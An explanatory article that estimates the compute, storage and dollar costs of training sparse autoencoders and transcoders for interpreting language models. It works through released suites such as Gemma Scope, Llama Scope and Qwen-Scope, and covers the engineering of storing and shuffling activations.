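# Compute and storage costs of interpretability tooling for large language models

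## What the tools are and what has to be paid for

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a large language model arrives at its output by examining the intermediate numbers it computes. Since 2023, much of this research has relied on tools that are themselves neural networks. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text, record its internal activity, and train a second network to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. They hope to use the results to trace hallucinations, debug odd behaviour and catch a model that deceives its users.

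The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAEs spread from small language models in 2023 to commercial ones in 2024, when Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4. The same year, Google DeepMind trained SAEs on its open Gemma 2 models and released them for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper describing that release, identifies the high cost of training as what limits SAE research outside industry.

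### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the residual stream as what every sublayer reads from and writes to.

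An activation is the vector at one place in a network for one token. The example model here is Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers long, according to the Gemma Team's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Each token therefore produces vectors thousands of numbers long at every layer.

Such a vector is hard to read one entry at a time, because the passages on which a neuron (a single unit of the network) takes a large value often have nothing in common. Shu and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. This works because a space of 3,584 dimensions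 has room for far more than 3,584 directions that are nearly at right angles, and because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. If this explanation is right, the readable units are directions in the space, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and computes

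$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e)$$

The matrix $W_e$ has $M$ rows, with $M$ much larger than $d$. Multiplying by it gives $M$ scores, each a measure of how far the activation points in one row's direction, and the vector $b_e$ shifts them. The function $\sigma$ then sets almost all of the scores to zero. From the few that survive, the decoder rebuilds the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

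Each of the $M$ columns of $W_d$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the columns with nonzero scores. The entries of this dictionary are the SAE's latents, and $M$ is its width. Lieberum and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for the concept a latent is meant to represent, a useful distinction because the two sometimes don't match.

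Training adjusts the matrices so as to make the following quantity small, averaged over billions of activations:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could copy its input without separating anything. Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. The SAEs in Gemma Scope use JumpReLU, a function that zeroes every score below a threshold learned separately for each latent. Those in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keep only the $k$ largest scores and drop the penalty. Both methods leave few latents active per token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes DeepMind's later release for its Gemma 3 models, reports targets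 of 10 to 150 active latents in dictionaries of 16,000 to a million.

The training objective does not reward latents for being interpretable, so researchers check afterwards by reading the text that activates a latent. Gao and colleagues found latents in GPT-4 for concepts as specialised as algebraic rings, but they judged that a large fraction of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single concept.

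### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and probes

A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input, again through a few active latents. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. This makes it easier to trace how a latent in one layer feeds a latent in a later one, because the connection between them depends partly on weights that are the same for every input. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents of each kind without knowing which tool they came from, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, so the change of target did not appear to make the latents harder to interpret. Transcoders can be just as wide as SAEs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders for the Qwen-3 models that have 163,840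 latents each.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 30 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to draw graphs of how the model reaches a particular answer. The graphs come out simpler than with one transcoder per layer. They may also mislead: an ICML 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, gives a toy case in which a CLT rewrites a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a significant up-front cost, since each latent needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to and the number of layer pairs grows with the square of the depth. (A crosscoder,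 which Gemma Scope 2 also includes, is a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once.)

Probes need less computation than SAEs. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen concept, such as whether a sentence is in French. For Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe on the residual stream has 3,585 parameters, one weight for each entry of the activation plus a constant. Researchers have to choose the concept beforehand and collect labelled examples of it. Gao and colleagues tested their SAEs with probes on 61 classification tasks. They liked how little computation the method needed, but warned that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE needs no labels and no list of concepts, which is much of the case for using the extra computation.

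### The items on the bill

Harvesting comes first. To get training data for an SAE, researchers run the model under study, the subject model, over $T$ tokens of text and record its activations. The subject model stays frozen, so this takes only forward passes, and a forward pass costs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the model uses. Counting each of these as one floating-point operation (FLOP), harvesting takes about

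$$2NT \text{ FLOP}$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters. For most models that means all of them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those count.

Then the activations have to go somewhere. For each site (a place within a layer where researchers record, such as the MLP output) they take up

$$T \times d \times b \text{ bytes}$$

with $b$ the bytes per number, 4 at 32-bit precision. The expansion over plain text is enormous. Eighteen bits are enough to identify a token in Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,128 entries, while the residual-stream vector for that token at a single layer fills 14,336 bytes. A transcoder needs two vectors per token, the MLP's input and its output. The activations also need shuffling, since neighbouring tokens come from the same document and resemble one another. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in buckets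 of about a million, and guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would have gained them little. (A team can also skip the disk and regenerate activations as it needs them, at the price of more harvesting.)

Training the SAE itself is the third item. Its two matrices hold $dM$ numbers each, so it has about $2dM$ parameters, the biases being negligible. Multiplying a vector by one of the matrices takes about $2dM$ FLOP. A training step needs six products of that size per token: the forward passes of encoder and decoder, and then the gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and a bias that the SAE subtracts from its input. That gives

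$$12dMT \text{ FLOP}$$

for a run over $T$ tokens. Gao and colleagues go through the same six operations and point out that only the encoder's forward pass has to touch every latent, so code that skips the zeros could in theory do the job with a sixth of the arithmetic. The formula is the price without that trick.

Large SAEs can waste computation because many of their latents stop activating on any input during training. These dead latents stay in the matrices but contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. When they took no precautions, up to 90% of latents died. A different initialisation and an extra loss term reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents.

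One SAE covers one site in one layer, at one width and one level of sparsity, so researchers need many to follow a computation through a model. They also can't know in advance which settings will work best. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but their latents tend to split a broad concept into narrow variants, and Lieberum and colleagues say it is unclear whether this helps or hurts in practice. Researchers therefore train suites, which are sets of SAEs or transcoders that cover a model systematically across a grid of settings. Gemma Scope covers three sites per layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) and, at one middle layer of the 9B model, seven widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. For every layer of five models, Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs at three sites, two widths and two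 sparsity levels, and transcoders at two widths and two sparsity levels, with and without an extra linear connection from input to output. If the grid is full, that makes 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders per layer, not counting the additional widths at selected layers and the versions for the chat-tuned models.

A trained latent is only a number in a list, so somebody has to find out what it responds to. People can do this for a few dozen latents, but not for the more than 30 million in Gemma Scope, so other language models do it instead. In the procedure McDougall and colleagues use to score latents, a model sees passages that activate the latent and passages that don't, and writes an explanation. A model then receives the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and has to sort them. Each latent takes at least two calls to a language model, so the cost grows with the number of latents, whether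 or not anyone ever looks at them.

Finally, running an SAE alongside its subject model adds at least the encoder's $2dM$ FLOP per token to the $2N$ the model already uses.

### One SAE on Gemma 2 9B

The table below applies these formulas to a single SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 billion tokens, the number Lieberum and colleagues used for this width. The last row gives the usual estimate for training Gemma 2 9B on its $D$ = 8 trillion tokens. That estimate uses a factor of 6 because the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

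| Item | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the SAE | $2dM$ | 0.94 billion |
| Harvesting | $2NT$ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Storage for one site, at 32 bits | $4Td$ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 TiB |
| Training the SAE | $12dMT$ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Training Gemma 2 9B | $6ND$ | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

The storage figure agrees with the "about 100TiB" that Lieberum and colleagues report (a tebibyte, TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The table uses 9.24 billion for $N$, which includes 0.92 billion embedding parameters. Leaving those out lowers the harvest compute to 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

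Reported timings also support the training figure. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and reported running the chips at 50.8% of their peak speed. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP for such a batch, which implies a peak of about 126 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Google's published figure is 123 trillion, so the formula must be close to the way they counted FLOP. At that speed, eight of these chips, which were already old in 2024, can train a good-sized SAE on 8 billion tokens in just over 24 hours.

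This is a tiny amount of compute compared with training the subject model, Gemma 2 9B. Training the SAE takes about 0.01% as much, and the harvest about 0.03%. These shares may be too high, because the 9B model learned from the output of a larger teacher model, and $6ND$ doesn't count the teacher's compute. If the teacher was the 27B Gemma 2 model and ran once over all 8 trillion tokens, its forward passes would roughly double the training total.

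For one SAE, then, harvesting is the larger expense, at 3.3 times the cost of training. But the two do not multiply in the same way. A single pass of the text through the subject model goes through all 42 layers, so researchers can record all 126 sites in it for the price of one harvest (though each site adds its own hundred or so tebibytes to the disks). Every SAE, on the other hand, needs its own training run. By the fourth SAE of this width, training has overtaken harvesting. Putting one on each of the 126 sites takes about 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, 40 times the cost of the harvest and 1.3% of the compute behind the subject model. (The attention sites come out slightly dearer than the others, because their vectors are 4,096 numbers long.)

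Greater width also raises the compute needed for training relative to harvesting activations, especially because wider SAEs usually get more data. The million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 16 billion tokens. Each takes 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, sixteen times as much as the SAE in the table, because it has eight times the latents and uses twice the tokens. That is more than twice the compute needed to harvest its activations. All these figures are for a single sparsity level, but Gemma Scope has several for every combination of layer, site and width.

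## What the makers of open releases report spending

One SAE of ordinary width on Gemma 2 9B takes about 0.01% of the model's training compute. Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues put the combined compute for these SAEs at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute in the paper, and at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's in the blog post announcing the release. Neither text gives the total in FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so $6ND$ gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²², or 21% of GPT-3's training compute. The two shares therefore describe the same amount, a little over 6 × 10²² FLOP.

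The blog post's 15% figure excludes "compute for generating distillation labels", meaning the compute spent on running the teacher model. If the teacher was the 27B model, including that compute would lower the share to between 7% and 8%. The 15% figure is appropriate for estimating how much compute a developer would have to add to the student's own training run.

### Rebuilding the total from the list of SAEs

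The paper lists the model, layers, sites, width and number of training tokens for everything released, so the formula $12dMT$ can be checked against the reported total. The list comes to 431 SAEs and 26 transcoders, before counting versions at different sparsity levels. The paper doesn't give the number of levels for each, but dividing "over 2,000" SAEs by 431 gives a bit under five, so the calculation below assumes five throughout. The vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers (2,048 at the attention site), and those in the 27B model's residual stream have 4,608.

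| Part of Gemma Scope | SAEs | Tokens each | FLOP for one sparsity level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 126 | 8 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| 9B, three layers, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 16 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 18% |
| 2B, three layers, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 16 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 12% |
| 2B, every layer and site, 65,536 latents | 78 | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9% |
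| 2B and 9B, every layer and site, 16,384 latents | 204 | 4 billion | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| The rest: other widths at one layer, the 27B model, the chat-tuned 9B model, transcoders | 17, plus 26 transcoders | 4 or 8 billion | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 7% |
| Total | 431, plus 26 transcoders | | 1.2 × 10²² | |

Five sparsity levels bring this to 6.0 × 10²² FLOP. Harvesting adds about 0.1 × 10²², and the rebuilt total of 6.1 × 10²² is within 10% of both reported figures. If the true average is 4.6 sparsity levels, as exactly 2,000 SAEs would imply, the total drops to 5.7 × 10²², which is within about 15% of both. Either total is close enough to trust the formula for releases whose developers give no total.

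Most of the money went on two decisions. One was to train SAEs with 131,072 latents at all 126 sites of the 9B model, which accounts for half the compute. The other was to train a few SAEs with a million latents. There are only six of those at each sparsity level, but they take 30% of the total. At the other end, the 204 narrowest SAEs make up almost half the collection by number and cost 4% of the compute. A version of Gemma Scope with only these SAEs would still have covered every layer and site of both models, for about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. (Whether narrow SAEs would have been as useful is another matter.)

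### GPU-hours and dollars

DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on its own TPUs, so there is no rental bill, but the cost of doing the same computation on rented Nvidia H100 GPUs can be roughly estimated. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic, 6.5 × 10²² FLOP would take about 45,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $113,000. A thousand of the older TPUv3 chips that did much of the work would take about 12 days, running at about half their peak speed.

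This is a modest sum for a company that trains language models, but a lot for a university group to spend on one set of tools for one family of models. The sum does not include the cost of disks.

The conversion also assumes well-tuned software, and measured GPU-hours can differ widely from the calculated figure. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a paper on using SAEs to choose training data, reports training times for two SAEs, both trained on layer 27 of a small model with the same 80 gigabytes of text. The SAE for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B took 29 hours on four A100s (the H100's predecessor), or 116 GPU-hours. The SAE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 44 hours on eight A100s, or 352 GPU-hours. Both SAEs have 64 times as many latents as their activations have entries, but the maths model's activation vectors are shorter, so its SAE is smaller. It took three times as many GPU-hours even though it needed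 only a little over half the training arithmetic, and the paper's description of the training doesn't explain the difference. At an assumed $1.50 per A100-hour, the two cost about $170 and $530, so almost any research group could afford to train a single SAE on a small model.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. They say it is, to their knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The first Gemma Scope used 20 pebibytes (about 22.5 petabytes), so storage grew roughly fivefold.

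This release has no published compute total, and the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues doesn't give the number of training tokens. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the training methods of the first release and describe only what they changed, so the compute estimate here assumes the earlier token counts: 4 billion for 16,384 latents, 16 billion for a million and 8 billion for the widths in between. The vector lengths and layer counts come from the published configurations of the Gemma 3 models.

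With these inputs, the SAEs at every layer and site take 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the transcoders at every layer take another 6.7 × 10²². The extra widths and sparsity levels at four layers of each model, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents, add about 5.2 × 10²². In total, the release's roughly 4,500 SAEs and transcoders take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 150,000 H100-hours at the same speed as before. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $375,000.

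This is about three and a half times the compute of the first Gemma Scope, and nearly half of it is for the 27B model. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, for which $6ND$ gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the whole suite would come to a little under a tenth of the compute used to train that model.

The reported 110 petabytes of storage is a partial check on the assumed average of 8 billion tokens. Recording one token at every site of all five models, plus the transcoders' inputs, produces about 2.5 million numbers, or 10 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Eight billion tokens would therefore fill 80 petabytes, leaving 30 for the longer training runs, the chat-tuned models and any spare data. If the chat-tuned models had needed no storage, the disks could have held 11 billion tokens per site. So the average can't have been much above 8 billion, unless the team recorded activations at lower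 precision or deleted and replaced data. It could have been lower, since the storage figure doesn't show how much of the data each SAE used.

The estimate is probably too low on balance, because it leaves out two groups of tools. The first is the versions for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues made these by training the finished SAEs and transcoders further on conversations, with responses generated by the models themselves. This second stage would double the total if it used as many tokens as the first, but would barely change it if it was short. The second group is the tools that span several layers, which include crosscoders on four layers of every model and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The paper gives no measured compute for these, and the amount depends on how much the team saved by skipping inactive latents and reusing finished weights.

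The trillion-parameter figure seems to count each SAE once, whatever the number of sparsity levels, so it probably understates the total trained by a factor of about four. The single-layer tools for the base models have more than 4 trillion parameters across every sparsity level and both kinds of transcoder, but about 1.5 trillion with one version of each. The first release seems to have been counted the same way. Its 431 SAEs have about 220 billion parameters at one sparsity level, which fits the "hundreds of billions" in the paper, but about 1.1 trillion at five levels.

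### Suites from other developers

Other open suites are mostly smaller, and their developers publish less about the cost. The earliest covered here is from a group at Fudan University and two Shanghai laboratories. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs and transcoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four training positions in each of 32 layers: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and a transcoder across the MLP. Each position has two widths (32,768 and 131,072 latents) and one sparsity level.

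In its main description of the training, Llama Scope reports using a public corpus called SlimPajama and 16-bit precision, which halves the bytes per activation, but doesn't give the number of tokens or the amount of compute. By the formula, each billion tokens would take 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP across the suite, or about 700 H100-hours. If training used 8 billion tokens, Llama Scope would have needed about an eighth as much compute as Gemma Scope, largely because Gemma Scope has five sparsity levels and includes million-latent SAEs.

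Llama Scope also compares its suite with two projects on proprietary models, which trained wider SAEs at a single layer. Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents at a late layer of GPT-4. Llama Scope and the Gemma releases instead spread their compute over every layer.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba's own model developers, covers more subject models than any other suite released in 2026. It includes residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The largest dense model has 27 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models have 30 and 35 billion, with about 3 billion active per token. The SAEs have between 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The suite contains 544 SAEs, counting both sparsity levels where the team trained two. The paper does not give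 the number of training tokens, but according to an Alibaba Cloud post, the team used 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data.

If each SAE saw those half a billion tokens once, Qwen-Scope took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the harvest. That is just over 1/75 of the compute used for Gemma Scope, and close to the compute for a single million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B. It amounts to fewer than 600 H100-hours, or about $1,400. Qwen-Scope took less compute mainly because its SAEs were trained on a sixteenth of the tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for most of theirs. It also covers one site per layer instead of three, has at most two sparsity levels and includes no very wide SAEs. The low token count doesn't seem to have left the suite full of dead latents, which the Qwen Team describe as negligible in almost all of the released SAEs. However, that is only one sign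 of quality, and it is weak evidence of how faithfully the SAEs represent what the models compute.

A month later, another group at Alibaba, with a co-author at the Beijing Institute of Technology, published SAEs for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all three sites at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and the residual stream at nine layers of the 8B model. The group used 14 of Nvidia's H20-3e GPUs and set aside 9 billion tokens of public text for training, but they don't say how long the GPUs ran. For the 1.7B model, they trained two widths at two sparsity levels, for a total of 336 SAEs. If each saw all 9 billion tokens, training them would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about six weeks on the 14 GPUs at 40% of their peak speed. They describe such training as highly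 resource-intensive, and their release stops partway through the 8B model, with the remaining layers to follow.

The table compares the suites. A dash marks a figure missing from the developers' main account of the training. The last column contains this section's own calculations.

| Suite | Subject models | Coverage | Training tokens per SAE | Reported compute | Reported storage | Estimated FLOP |
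|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Three sites at every layer, 16,384 to 1 million latents | 4 to 16 billion | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training | About 20 PiB | 6 × 10²² |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | Four positions at every layer, 32,768 and 131,072 latents | — | — | — | 1 × 10²¹ per billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, all five sizes | Three sites and transcoders at every layer, 16,384 to 1 million latents | — | — | About 110 PB | 2 × 10²³, without chat and multi-layer versions |
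| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream at every layer, 32,768 to 131,072 latents | 0.5 billion | — | — | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Chat-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | Three sites at every layer of the two smaller models | Up to 9 billion | 14 GPUs, hours not given | — | 3 × 10²¹ for the 1.7B model |

Individuals can spend even less by training on a narrower range of text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains one SAE with 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Its maker trained each SAE on only 110 million tokens, all of them programming text. The formulas give 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the entire job, including the harvest, which is about 16 hours on one H100 and costs around $40. Gemma Scope took 2,500 times as much compute, so the cost of a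 suite means little unless its width, sites, sparsity levels and tokens are also known.

Publishing a suite can save other groups from repeating the work, which is one reason He, Shu and colleagues give for releasing Llama Scope. Much of the work is still repeated. In May and June 2026 alone, three papers reported new SAEs for some version of Qwen3-1.7B: *Qwen-Scope*, *Teach the Way It Thinks*, and the paper on the suite for the chat-tuned models. The researchers wanted different text, sites or versions of the model. The field's total spending on a popular model is the sum of all such efforts, and no single release reports it.

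### What the totals leave out

A reported total may cover only the runs that ended in a released file, and developers of language models sometimes say so. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released version of its model and notes that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (runs that change one design choice to see its effect). The Gemma Scope paper has no such note, so it is unclear whether its figure of "over 20%" of GPT-3's training compute includes experiments. In the rebuilt total, the released SAEs and harvesting account for at least 85% of the reported compute, so either the experiments were small or the team didn't count them.

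The total leaves out the sweeps over multiple layers and sites that Lieberum and colleagues ran to choose one of their settings, the bandwidth used in learning the JumpReLU thresholds. They also kept activations on disk, partly so that they could retrain SAEs at will. Research from before the release isn't in the total either. They repeat results from an earlier study by some of the same authors, which compared three SAE designs of 131,072 latents at all sites of three layers in Gemma 2 9B. If those 27 SAEs also used 8 billion tokens each, training them at a single sparsity level took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2% of the release's compute. The number of other such comparisons is unknown.

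The abandoned work is easier to see for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs and wrote special code for them, then released only JumpReLU models. They also tried starting their multi-layer tools from simple combinations of single-layer ones, but this produced many redundant latents, so they developed another method. An estimate based on the list of released models leaves out all of this work.

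A FLOP count also leaves out time when chips are reserved but not calculating, which anyone renting GPUs by the hour still pays for. Lieberum and colleagues mention interruptions and crashes that left some training jobs behind others. They also found that for small SAEs, moving data onto the chips could take longer than the training step.

Neither Gemma Scope paper reports the cost of labour. The first has ten authors and the second has six, and the acknowledgements in both list other people who helped with engineering, demonstrations or teaching materials. For the first release, labour may well have cost more than the rental bill of about $113,000, because a single experienced engineer at a leading AI company probably costs more than that in a year.

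## Storing and moving the activations

The bill of about $113,000 for renting Gemma Scope's compute excludes storage. At cloud companies' list prices, storing the release's 20 pebibytes of activations for one month would cost almost four times as much. An SAE does little arithmetic on each activation, so it goes through data quickly, and engineers have to find ways to write, shuffle and read that data fast enough to keep up.

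### How fast the data has to arrive

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations as raw bytes in files of 10 to 20 GiB. One site in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens, and they estimated that all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models together took about 17 PiB of the 20 PiB total. The rest was for the longer training runs, the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens. The whole collection would fill more than 1,100 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, without backup copies.

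The disks also have to be fast. When eight TPUv3 chips trained a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B, they processed a batch of 4,096 activations (59 megabytes) every 45 milliseconds, so the disks had to supply 1.2 GiB per second to avoid delaying training. Reading the same tokens as plain text, at about four bytes each, would require only about 0.4 megabytes per second.

The required speed depends on the width of the SAE. An activation occupies $4d$ bytes at 32-bit precision and takes $12dM$ FLOP to train on, so chips that sustain $F$ FLOP per second use up

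$$\frac{F}{3M} \text{ bytes per second}$$

Narrower SAEs need activations delivered faster because they require less arithmetic per activation. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 8 gigabytes of activations per second for an SAE with 16,384 latents, 1 gigabyte for one with 131,072, and 0.13 gigabytes for one with a million. These rates don't depend on the length of the activation vector, $d$, because the storage and the arithmetic per activation are both proportional to it.

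Training SAEs with different sparsity levels at the same site multiplies the reads. Five SAEs that each fetch their own copy of the data would need about 6 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this with shared data servers. Each site and layer had several servers, and each server read its own contiguous slice of the data so that the disks worked in parallel. A server kept a buffer of batches in memory and supplied them to every training job for that site, so one read from disk could serve all the jobs. As the jobs requested more data, the server replaced the oldest batches with new ones.

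The jobs ran at different speeds because the SAEs had different widths and some jobs crashed or temporarily lost their machines. Each job kept a record of the batches it had processed. If it fell behind, the servers went through the dataset again and supplied the batches it had missed. As a result, two SAEs that were meant to differ only in sparsity may have been trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth this inconsistency.

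McDougall and colleagues note that when a tool spans several layers, the input batch for each training step grows in proportion to the number of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. A cross-layer transcoder for it needs the input and output of every MLP for each token, which comes to 240 kilobytes, 52 times as much as an SAE reads at one site. These vectors must all belong to the same token, so any shuffling has to keep the data for different layers aligned.

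### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Even a toy model can produce this much data. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The training set grew to 100 billion activations of 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). That is nearly as much data as for one site of Gemma 2 9B, because Anthropic used about twelve times as many activations.

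At first, all the activations fit on one GPU and shuffling them was trivial. When they outgrew memory, the team chose a method that was quick to implement. They generated a random order for the whole dataset and split the work among $K$ jobs, each producing one $K$th of the shuffled output. Every job read through all of the data and saved only the activations that belonged in its share.

Each job in this scheme reads the whole dataset, however small its own share, so adding jobs does not shorten the reading time. At 1 gigabyte per second, a job takes 28 hours to read 100 terabytes. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, a dataset of that size needs 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 petabytes. Anthropic's shuffles took hours at first and later took days.

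The replacement works in passes. In the first pass, each of $N$ jobs reads its own $N$th of the data, shuffles it and splits the result into $K$ files. The first files from all the jobs hold the activations for the first $K$th of the final order, which still need to be shuffled among themselves. The second files hold the second $K$th, and so on. This turns one shuffle into $K$ separate shuffles, each $K$ times smaller. If each one fits in memory, a machine can finish it directly. Otherwise the team runs another pass.

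In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory and writes a hundred files of 1 gigabyte. One pass is enough to shuffle 100 gigabytes, two are enough for 10 terabytes, three for a petabyte and four for 100 petabytes. The 100-terabyte dataset would therefore take three passes. The first splits it into a hundred piles of 1 terabyte, the second splits those into 10,000 piles of 10 gigabytes, and the third shuffles each pile in memory. The jobs read 300 terabytes in total instead of 100 petabytes.

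Anthropic wrote the post to recruit engineers, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. But Anthropic acknowledges in the post that the problem wasn't new, that better solutions surely exist, and that the team stopped thinking about shuffling once this one was in place. DeepMind avoided most of the work by using buckets of a million activations. For the 9B model's residual stream, each bucket is 13 GiB, small enough for a single machine to hold in memory.

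### A harvest from a trillion-parameter model

Anthropic's toy model was easy to run. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a model that is hard to run, Kimi K2 Thinking. This mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has about a trillion parameters, of which some 32 billion are active for each token. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and the post also advertises the company's engineering to customers and recruits.

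Goodfire adapted SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models at high speed. Harvesting activations suits such a program because the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. But SGLang gets some of its speed by joining tokens from unrelated documents into one long batch and by cutting long documents into chunks. This mixes the activations together, so Goodfire had to label them to reassemble each document's activations.

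The model is also spread over eight GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs merged their partial results, so it didn't have to piece vectors together later. To avoid holding up the model, the GPU first copied each batch of activations to a spare area of its memory. A separate process moved the copy to the computer's main memory, and another sorted and compressed it and wrote it to disk.

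With this setup, a node of eight GPUs collected activations for 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, and the compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

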